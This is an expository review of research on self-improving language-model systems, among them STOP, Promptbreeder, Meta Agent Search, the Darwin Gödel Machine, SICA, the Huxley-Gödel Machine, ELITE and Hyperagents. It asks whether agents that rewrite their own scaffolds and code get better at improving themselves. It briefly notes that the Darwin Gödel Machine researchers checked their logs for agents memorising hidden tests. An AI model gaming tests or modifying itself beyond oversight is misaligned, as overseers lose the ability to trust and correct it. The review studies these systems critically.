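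Many of the proposals could not have worked. Most of the genetic algorithms GPT-4 wrote mutated programs by changing random characters or combined them by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, which almost always produces broken code. Only a few had the language model combine the programs. One local search tried swapping round brackets for square ones. The loop did not adopt every strategy it generated, and some of the examples came from an earlier version of the seed.

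Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the methods were not new and say the novelty was in applying them automatically to this problem. This still goes beyond Yampolskiy's program that optimises its own code, which can apply only the techniques its author put in, because GPT-4 supplied techniques that were missing from the seed. But the model never changed, so each round drew on the same ideas and the same skill at coding them. The researchers did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts had built by hand.

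The changes also seemed to get smaller. Later rounds tended to keep the current improver's central idea and add refinements such as caching, but there were exceptions. In one ten-round run, the first change tied the temperature to the number of calls made, the second added a rule for stopping early, and the program did not begin switching between exploring new solutions and refining good ones until the seventh round. The overall pattern is a qualitative observation from reading the generated code and does not measure how much each round helped.

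### Did it get better at improving itself?

STOP's scores measure how well each version improves parity code. The loop, however, uses each version to improve an improver, and measuring that skill would take another same-start comparison. The seed and the third-round improver would each receive a copy of the seed's code and the same budget, and the researchers would compare the improvers they wrote:

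û(I₃(û, I₀, L)) > û(I₀(û, I₀, L))

The right-hand side is the score of I₁, which the experiment measured. The left-hand side needs a run that the published experiments do not include. In the actual loop, I₀, I₁ and I₂ each rewrote itself, so each version worked on a different starting program. STOP therefore has the diagonal problem for improvers, though it avoids it for parity code.

The researchers chose improvers by their results on other programs because they thought such improvers would probably also be good at improving themselves. But they note that a better improver of downstream tasks need not be better at optimising itself, and they give this as one reason why performance did not rise steadily in individual runs. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed improvers that made random replacements in lines of code, with a low probability for each line. These replacements could leave a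 short parity solution undamaged, but they would damage the much longer code of the improver itself.

Directly scoring the ability to improve improvers is harder than it sounds, because the definition is circular. A good improver of improvers is one that produces good improvers of improvers, and so on. An appendix to the STOP paper offers a way out, using a program M that takes a score and returns a solution without needing a starting one. A biased coin decides how to score M:

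- with probability λ, M's score is its average result ũ(M) on ordinary tasks;
- with probability 1 − λ, M first builds a successor, and the same rule scores the successor.

If λ is ½, M's own results get half the weight, its successor's results get a quarter, the next successor's get an eighth, and so on. If λ is 1, only the ordinary tasks count, which is how STOP's experiments scored improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that even under the recursive score, a program that reproduces itself might just as easily be a bad optimiser as a good one, because only the seed steers the process towards higher scores.

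The Self-Taught Optimizer paper states that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays the same. People also set the tasks, the meta-utility, the budgets and the number of rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-4 can improve the program it uses to improve ordinary programs, though part of the gain came from searching more widely. It is not evidence that such gains compound.

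### Promptbreeder and its mutation prompts

A system from Google DeepMind, published at about the same time, also tried to improve its own method of improvement, but it worked on prompts instead of programs. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, kept a population of 50 units, each typically made up of two task prompts, which tell a model how to answer questions, and one mutation prompt, which tells it how to rewrite them. A new task prompt P′ comes from sending the model the mutation prompt M followed by the old task prompt P:

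P′ = LLM(M + P)

Units compete in pairs on a batch of 100 training questions, and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser. Some mutations change the mutation prompt itself. The program gives the model that prompt with a fixed instruction, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and immediately uses the result to rewrite the unit's task prompt. A useful mutation prompt can therefore survive along with the good task prompts it produces.

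Over 20 to 30 generations, Promptbreeder produced prompts with which Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 83.9% of the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark without worked examples. OPRO, a rival method that relied on a single mutation prompt, reached 80.2%. The two methods differ in many ways, so the gap does not show how much evolving the mutation prompts helped.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time, comes closer. Fernando and colleagues replaced the mutation of mutation prompts with ordinary mutations and compared the runs, using a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. The full system did better on most of the mathematics datasets and on a hate-speech dataset. But the largest benefit came from a different component, which rewords the problem description to create the first task prompts. Like other comparisons of an evolving improver with a frozen one, this test does not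 show that a late mutation prompt beats an early one on the same task prompt.

Promptbreeder also limits its recursion. It rewrites its mutation prompts, but the instruction for rewriting them never changes, and neither do the rules of the competition. The researchers list the fixed structure of the prompting as a limitation. STOP lets its improver change any part of its own search code, so the improver has far more freedom and more ways to break itself.

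### What later researchers made of STOP

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues judged that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open-source model of the time. That judgement and the decline with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral do not predict how the loop would behave with current models, but they do suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill before rewriting its scaffold helps at all. Chen and colleagues classed STOP's result as mixed because it depends on the model.

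*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) groups STOP with systems that improve code while the model stays fixed, and argues that enlarging the scaffold helps only as far as the frozen model allows. If that is right, a better improver can use more of the model's ability but cannot add to it, and gains from a loop like STOP's should eventually level off.

Later systems have mostly expanded what the self-improvement loop can edit. *Dalek* (2026) calls STOP a minimal form of recursive self-improvement and describes how researchers moved from optimising prompts to optimising workflows and scaffolds, and then the optimiser's code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* counts the Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent as a step beyond STOP because they modify their own running logic or implementation. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) treats STOP as a motivation for the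 Darwin Gödel Machine, which also requires each new agent to remain able to modify itself.

STOP's transfer table leaves open whether a rewritten scaffold does more than use its budget more fully, and the same question applies to these systems. According to *Dalek*, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scaffold evolution with giving a model more computation when it answers. When feedback and computation budgets were matched, evolution did not consistently do better, and its gains transferred poorly to held-out tasks.

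## Does a program that designs new agents become a better designer?

In STOP, each round produces the improver used in the next. Meta Agent Search, the program in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), instead keeps the same code and instructions throughout. It saves each agent it writes, with its score, in an archive that it consults before writing the next. Because only the archive changes, the program can become a better designer only by learning from it. A later test suggests that the original version does not improve in this way.

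### How the search works

An agent in this system is a Python function that takes a question, calls a language model as many times as its code specifies, and returns an answer. One agent might collect five answers and return the most common, while another might use a second call to criticise the answer from the first. A framework of under 100 lines handles the calls and formats the prompts, so the designer, which Hu and colleagues call the meta agent, writes only this function. Because the function can contain any code, the designer controls the agent's whole workflow, whereas Promptbreeder could change only prompts.

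Each round has five steps:

1. The designer, which runs on GPT-4o, receives the full archive. At the start this usually holds seven well-known hand-designed agents.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
3. It reviews its draft twice, first to check that the design is new and free of errors, then to compare the code with a list of common mistakes.
4. The program runs the agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
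5. The agent enters the archive with its score.

A search lasts 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on other tasks. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The new agents use GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than the designer's, but a run still costs $300 to $500, most of it for testing the agents.

The best ARC agent the designer wrote generates five candidate programs and discards any that fail all of the puzzle's examples. For each remaining program, it requests "human-like" feedback, three expert reviews and three revisions, and a final call combines the best three programs into an answer. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, compared with five or six for the majority-vote agent in the starting archive. One step is described as removing repetition from the feedback, but the code splits the text into single words, drops the duplicates and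 rejoins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model revises its program using scrambled feedback.

### Gains in the agents

Hu and colleagues used four benchmarks to compare the agents from their search with the best hand-designed agent. They also ran the search from an empty archive.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
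| MGSM, school math in several languages (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and math are large. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are within the margins of error, and Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge those questions require, which no scaffold can supply. The margins account for variation between test questions but not between searches, so the empty archive's 14-point advantage in math may be partly due to chance.

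Some of the agents also worked outside the domain they were designed for. The best agent from the MGSM search solved 69.5% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent, and all three of the top MGSM agents beat the hand-designed ones on reading comprehension. They had no advantage on GPQA. Agents that the designer developed for ARC with GPT-3.5 also did well with stronger models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. The researchers had picked these agents by their scores on the same 60 test puzzles, though with a different model, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage a little.

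All of these are first-order gains. The transfer results measure agents that answer questions and don't design anything, so they don't show whether the designer improved. Hu and colleagues used the same prompts, review steps and language model in every round. They also ran a separate search for each domain, so the designer in the science search had no access to anything from the math search. They list improving the meta agent itself, which they call "higher-order ADAS", as future work.

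The archive could still make this fixed program a better designer. Hu and colleagues point to the ARC run, where the winning feedback mechanism combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. But GPT-4o had already learned about expert roles and feedback from published work, and it might have combined them without an archive. Researchers need to test a designer without an archive to find out.

### What happens without the archive

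El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran that control in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They rebuilt the search with the same two kinds of model, the same four benchmarks and 30 rounds, and varied only which earlier agents the designer received. The cumulative version gave it all of them, as in Meta Agent Search. The parallel version gave it only the seven hand-designed agents in every round, so the rounds were 30 separate attempts at the same request. The evolutionary version gave it the seven highest-scoring agents so far. The table shows scores averaged over the four benchmarks and three runs.

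| Agents the designer received | Best agent, training questions | Average of the best 15 agents, training questions | Best agent, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier agents | 55.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the hand-designed agents | 60.0 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| The seven best so far | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 |

All three searches produced first-order gains, beating the best hand-designed agent's average of 49.0 on the held-out questions. The designer that saw all earlier designs, up to 29 of them, did worst of the three, below even the parallel version, which had no record of them. Its longer prompts also made it the most expensive to run. Comparing these two versions is close to a same-start test of the archive, because the parallel version always uses the designer from round one.

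Choosing which earlier designs to keep in the prompt repaired the damage. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version learns from earlier designs, and it had the best averages on the training questions. On held-out questions, its lead over the parallel version disappeared. With three runs, and a spread of up to 7.8 points between runs on a single benchmark, the results are too noisy to show which of the two is better. They give no evidence that a designer with a well-chosen archive outperforms one that starts afresh each time.

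It is less clear why a full archive should hurt. One possible reason, which El and colleagues did not test, is that the prompt calls for "interestingly new" agents, so a longer archive rules out more of the sensible designs and pushes the designer towards odd ones. Consistent with this, the cumulative version produced the agents with the least similar results and the highest running costs.

The agents the searches produced also varied less than their number suggests. El and colleagues found that the agents got many of the same questions right, especially in the evolutionary version. If the agents had different strengths, a system could send each question to the agent best suited to it. Counting a question as solved if any agent got it right, the 90 parallel agents from all three runs solved 95.9% of the training questions on average over the benchmarks, against 94.2% for the cumulative agents.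 These figures overstate what such a system could achieve, since 90 agents guessing at random would between them get almost every multiple-choice question right.

El and colleagues then calculated when a search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs D, and the agent it finds costs c per question and answers a share a correctly, while the best hand-designed agent costs c_h and answers a share a_h. The new agent has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions exceeds

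n = D / (a·c_h/a_h − c)

If a $300 search finds an agent that gets 60% of questions right, a hand-designed agent gets 50% right, and both cost 4 cents per question, the search breaks even after 37,500 questions. If the new agent costs 5 cents per question, it costs more per correct answer than the hand-designed one, so the search never pays for itself. In the experiments, the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. No other combination of method and benchmark broke even at any scale. The calculation assumes a wrong answer costs nothing beyond the price of the attempt, so it undervalues the search where mistakes are expensive.

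### Random sampling and majority votes

If a designer without an archive does as well as one with a carefully chosen archive, simpler methods might match the whole search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two such methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent sampling sends a model the same request many times and keeps the best program. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, then includes a few random ones that ran without errors, regardless of score, in the requests for the next batch. They compared both methods mainly with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system that evolves programs. With a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six.

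The researchers' choices often mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, all methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all methods reached 0.3482. People wrote both formulations, and the search could not change them.

The researchers used Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling to design agents that answer questions from the AIME, an American math competition. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano and could make at most ten calls per question. Each method selected the agent that scored highest on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each, and the researchers tested the selected agents on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they used a scaffold that runs the model five or ten times on the same question and returns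 the most common answer.

On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat the winner of every search. The vote lost about five points between the two years, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder, while the searches' winners lost more than ten. Choosing winners for scores that were high partly by luck would produce about that much extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points with the usual three attempts. The highest of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points too high on average. When the researchers retested the winners with ten attempts per question, the validation scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve's winner had no advantage over the one from independent sampling.

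One fix that takes little compute is to test every scaffold roughly and retest only the top fifth with more attempts. Gideoni and colleagues also replaced the average score with the probability that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. With both changes, independent sampling picked a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners and did about as well as the ten-answer vote, which a programmer can write in a few lines without the expense of a search.

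The experiment is a weaker test of Meta Agent Search's designer than of its results, because that designer ran on GPT-4o and the independent sampling designer ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tried Gemini with Meta Agent Search, but Gemini often wrote agents that failed.

The vote also did well on benchmarks other than the AIME. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-answer vote with six automatic design systems, including Meta Agent Search, on four harder benchmarks. The vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard math questions, where some automatic designs helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2024, the same vote had scored only 28.2% on MGSM, against 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, so its advantage depends on the model and the questions.

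### What detailed records add

Defenders of search can reply that these experiments gave the designer too little to learn from. An archive of code and scores shows which agents failed but not why. Hu and colleagues made the same point and suggested that a future designer read the detailed logs of each agent's attempts. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) describes a successor that reads these logs and samples from its archive instead of reading all of it.

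*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. The designer agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.6. It has access to the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold, and it chooses which files to read. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. On three text-classification tasks, the scaffold it produced averaged 48.6% on held-out questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Another scaffold raised scores on 200 olympiad-level math problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

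An ablation in the classification experiment varied what the designer could see in the archive. With only code and scores, which is roughly what Meta Agent Search provides, the designer's median scaffold scored 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries raised this only to 34.9%, but with the full logs the median was 50.0%. These scores probably come from the tasks used during the search, since the best, 56.7%, is well above the held-out result. Even so, the gap is large, and it makes El and colleagues' result weaker evidence about designers with better records.

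Other work does not settle whether elaborate search is worthwhile. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that Gideoni and colleagues' baselines did worse on the three domains it covers, but its own preferred method is also simple. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), independent sampling often matches evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens.

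Lee and colleagues' ablation compares two designers, and the one with access to the logs does better. But people gave it that access, and the designer's program stays fixed for the whole run. The gain also may not depend on the record growing, because a designer might learn as much from the detailed logs of the first few scaffolds as from those of fifty. To test whether growth helps, researchers could run a same-start comparison of the designer with its round 5 archive against the same designer with its round 25 archive. If it did better with the later archive, that would be a second-order gain that the system had produced itself.

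Even that gain would come only from knowing more about which scaffolds work for one kind of question. The designer would still read the record and choose what to try next in the same way as before. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a fixed designer achieved little or nothing at grading olympiad math proofs, a task outside the usual question-answering benchmarks. A designer that starts out that weak adds few useful designs to its archive.

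## Is an agent that codes better also better at modifying itself?

Meta Agent Search separates the program that designs agents from the agents it designs, so a better agent never leads to a better designer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agents that fix bugs in other people's software also edit their own code, and DGM's designers expect skill at fixing bugs to carry over to self-editing. The evidence for this is suggestive. When the original agent made all the edits, the system improved about two fifths less, but the experiments never had an early and a late agent edit the same code. Later work found that an agent's own test score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do, and that agents can improve nearly as much without test scores to guide them.

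### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one deliberately simple coding agent. It consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each of the 80 iterations in a run adds at most one new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
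2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, studies a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

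w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Weak agents stay in play because an edit that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later. In one run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent.

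Zhang and colleagues assume that "self-improvement is fundamentally a coding task", so an agent with a higher benchmark score should also be better at modifying itself. They call this a key assumption of their method.

### What the agents gained

On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The best open-source agent designed by people, among those whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks.

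Many of the edits repaired obvious weaknesses. The SWE-bench agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also checked its patches and, if one was empty or changed only test files, tried again, up to three attempts in all. Later versions generated several solutions and had a language model choose among them.

These edits carried over to some other models but not all. The search on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The Polyglot search used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and its edits helped Claude very little, raising the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count this as further evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of little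 more than a point suggest that the edits mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Either way, these are all first-order gains.

### Freezing the agent that makes the edits

To find out what self-modification contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent made every edit. Edited agents still entered the archive and served as parents, but the starting agent modified their code. Two other versions changed the choice of parent. One always picked the best agent so far, and the other had no archive and kept only the latest agent that could still edit code.

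| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Freezing the improver removed 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench (37%) and 10 of the 24 gained on Polyglot (42%), so an improver that never changed produced about three fifths of the gain. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, although the agents in that version did modify themselves. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are handwritten, and the agents cannot change them.

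The frozen run on SWE-bench improved early and then levelled off, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for continued progress. The best support for a second-order gain is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% (41 of 80) in the full run and 32.5% (26 of 80) in the frozen run. The likely reason is that the starting agent's editing tool makes it reproduce a whole file to change one line. In the full run, its descendants acquired a more precise tool and could use it to modify themselves, while the frozen agent kept using the old one. If so, the second-order gain is real, but much of it comes from a one-time repair to the editing tool.

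Other details make this reading less secure. The version without an archive also produced working children 32.5% of the time, so letting agents edit themselves was not enough to raise the rate. All the runs had the same number of attempts, but on SWE-bench the full run cost about $22,000, while the frozen and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full version three times on Polyglot, and it scored 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The frozen version's 28.0% is therefore unlikely to be due to bad luck alone, but they report no repeats of that version.

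Above all, the frozen and evolving improvers worked on different agents after the first few iterations. A same-start comparison would have the starting agent and the best final agent each modify the starting code, with the same instructions from o1 and the same number of attempts, and then compare the resulting agents. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test. By their estimate, testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5, so testing 20 modified agents from each of the two would cost about $200, plus the cost of making the edits.

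### The instructions come from outside the agent

In the main description of the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent analyses its own failures and proposes the next feature. In the version the researchers ran, o1 did this instead, because they found it reasoned better than the other available models. Its prompt uses a fixed, handwritten template that summarises how the agent's code is organised and gives advice such as keeping tools general and avoiding endless loops. The prompt also includes the agent's code, the record of the failed attempt, the patch the agent submitted and the hidden tests the patch had to pass. From this, o1 must choose one improvement and write it up as a bug report or feature request.

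The parent then receives a task much like those in SWE-bench, which makes it more plausible that coding skill carries over. But o1 has already worked out what is holding the agent back, which is the part of self-improvement least like bug fixing, so the agents cannot get better at that part. They can get better at improving themselves only by carrying out instructions more reliably, and an agent that carried out every instruction perfectly would have no further gains of this kind to make.

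Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose itself. They checked the logs and edits for signs that the agents had memorised the hidden tests, and found none. *Hyperagents* describes the instruction step as tailored to coding tasks and to improving coding agents, which matters when researchers apply the system to other work.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system in which the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents and results, then itself chooses an improvement and makes it. The ranking of agents gives half its weight to test score and a quarter each to cost and time per task. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, the share of problems solved in a set of 50 from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA began with an agent that could only overwrite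 files, and it soon built itself more precise editing tools.

The agent from iteration 9 solved 47% of the problems, the one from iteration 13 solved only 27%, and the next one solved 53%. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone, so some of these swings are probably noise. On mathematics and science questions the system improved little, because o3-mini, which it could call, already did well alone. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would help with later improvements and that the gains would compound. They report no run with a frozen improver, so their experiment doesn't show whether the later agents were better than the first at choosing or making improvements.

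### Does a high score predict good descendants?

If coding skill carries over to self-modification, agents with high scores should have successful descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished run, they found the best score among its descendants and correlated it with the score that DGM or SICA would have used to judge the agent. A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's own score perfectly predicts its best descendant's score, and 0 would mean that the two scores have no linear relationship.

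| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, in DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled score of the agent's family, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The correlations in the table give more weight to predictions based on more test results. Squaring them shows that an agent's own score accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The unweighted DGM correlations, 0.406 and 0.357, lead to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues call the gap the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity means the capacity to produce better agents in later generations.

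The mismatch does make an agent's own score a poor guide for choosing parents, but it doesn't directly measure how well the agent edits. The best-descendant figure can only fall or stay level along a family line, because an agent's descendants include all those of its children. Suppose four agents, each the child of the one before, score 20%, 35%, 50% and 48%. The best descendants of the first three score 50%, 50% and 48%. Scores rose over those three agents while the best-descendant figure fell, which would lower the correlation whether or not the agents were becoming better editors.

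Inheritance has the opposite effect. A child begins as a copy of its parent, so an agent that solves half its tasks will have children that solve about half, even if its edits achieve nothing. Scores from 60 tasks or fewer are also imprecise, which weakens any correlation. The descendants' results therefore depend on the quality of the code they inherited, their ancestor's place in the tree and the skill of the agents that edited them. Only the last is a second-order gain, and isolating it would again require a same-start comparison.

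The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses descendants' results to choose its parents. It pools the tests that an agent and all its descendants have passed and failed, randomly draws a plausible value for each family's true success rate, and expands the agent with the highest draw. Draws vary more for families with few results, so those families are still sometimes chosen, but the draws vary less as the budget runs out. When Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation for this pooled score, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that held its best descendant, so that the score would not include the results it was meant to predict. The pooled score still has an advantage over an agent's own score because it uses the results of relatives that share most of their code. It adds nothing to the assessment of a new agent until that agent has descendants.

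The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, while DGM and SICA run a whole batch of tests on each new agent as soon as they create it. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run so far. After 800 tests, that rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. The system can therefore run more tests on a promising family of agents and few on a failing one.

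Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each and newer models than in the original experiments:

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best and needed less than half as many processor hours as DGM on SWE-bench. But its lead there is two tasks out of 60, and the comparison has no margins of error. SICA's SWE-bench run also hit repeated errors after 360 tests. Even if the lead is real, people wrote the better selection rule, and the agents cannot edit it. The comparison suggests that the search among self-modifying agents improved, not that the agents became better at modifying themselves.

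### Improving without test scores

A more radical test removes the scores altogether. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that never runs its new agents on benchmark tasks during the search. Five of the paper's eight researchers had also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

In each of ten generations, ELITE proposes seven improvements based on weaknesses in the current agent's code and implements each on a separate copy of the agent. It discards copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the program loads. A language model then reads the surviving versions, identifies which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and combines a compatible set into a single new agent. The new agent replaces its parent only if it passes stricter checks, including short trials of its tools and main routine,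 but no step measures whether it solves more tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software projects. DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used their results on these tasks to guide the search. All three systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same starting agent. The researchers then tested the finished agents on two benchmarks not used in any of the searches. The first four rows and the last row are averages over three runs, except for the starting agent, which made no run. The other two rows come from single runs.

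| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the highest-scoring of the seven versions | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE, one change per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE, no basic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

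ELITE came within three points of DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the tasks that had guided those two systems, and it beat both on the other benchmarks. It cost about $8 a run, compared with $45 for DGM and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again scored lower on SWE-bench Pro (45.6%, against 50.0% and 48.3%) and higher on the other two benchmarks, but the other two systems had only one run each.

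DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27 or 28 points on SWE-bench Pro, and ELITE gained nearly as much without seeing any scores. Selecting on scores therefore accounts for little of the gain in this setting, and overfitting cannot explain most of it. When Ren and colleagues had ELITE keep the highest-scoring version in each generation, its result on SWE-bench Pro rose by about six points, but on Polyglot the agent finished below where it had started. That pattern fits overfitting, though a single run is weak evidence.

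Most of the improvement seems to come from the model's first sensible repairs to a weak starting agent. In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed afterwards, six of the seven versions in the first successful generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so almost any of them would have worked about as well. The combined agent scored 81.7%, 21.7 points above the starting agent. Four more accepted updates added only five points in total, and the score fell twice during them.

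ELITE still selects, however, because it discards agents that do not work. Without these checks, the final agents did worse than the starting agent on the two transfer benchmarks and no better on SWE-bench Pro. This may also help explain why the archive matters in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), where about half of all new agents could not edit code and a search with no archive could get stuck with a poor agent. The version of ELITE that makes one change per generation is similar to DGM without an archive, yet it gained 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, while DGM without an archive gained 3 on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in models, benchmarks and checks, but a more reliable model plausibly makes an archive less necessary for recovering from bad edits.

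Better starting agents have fewer flaws that are easy to fix. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted update, 80.0% by the third and 83.3% by the sixth. It also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. Here the first edit was not the largest source of improvement, perhaps because the agents got better at editing, or perhaps only because of the order in which the model found useful changes. None of Ren and colleagues' ablations has the starting agent make every edit, so the later gains could be due as much to its original skill as to anything later agents acquired.

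## What happens when the agent can edit its own improvement procedure?

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, but a separate, human-written diagnosis step determines what they change. *Hyperagents*, which Meta published in March 2026 and revised on 3 November, removes that step and makes the whole improver editable by the agent. In its clearest experiment, improvers that had evolved on two tasks were compared with the original improver on a third, all starting from the same agent. The evolved improvers did far better, which is a second-order gain. But the starting agent could not give its answers in the required format, and much of the gain may come from the evolved improvers being better at finding and fixing that kind of fault. The experiments do not show that the gains compound.

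### One program for both jobs

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. If a fixed improver limits a system, adding a second program to improve the improver only moves the limit up a level, because the second program is also fixed. The meta agent doesn't need another program above it because it can edit itself.

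The first hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent can run shell commands and edit files, and its whole prompt is an instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder. The meta agent's program also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the first prompt includes neither, so the model has little to guide its first edits.

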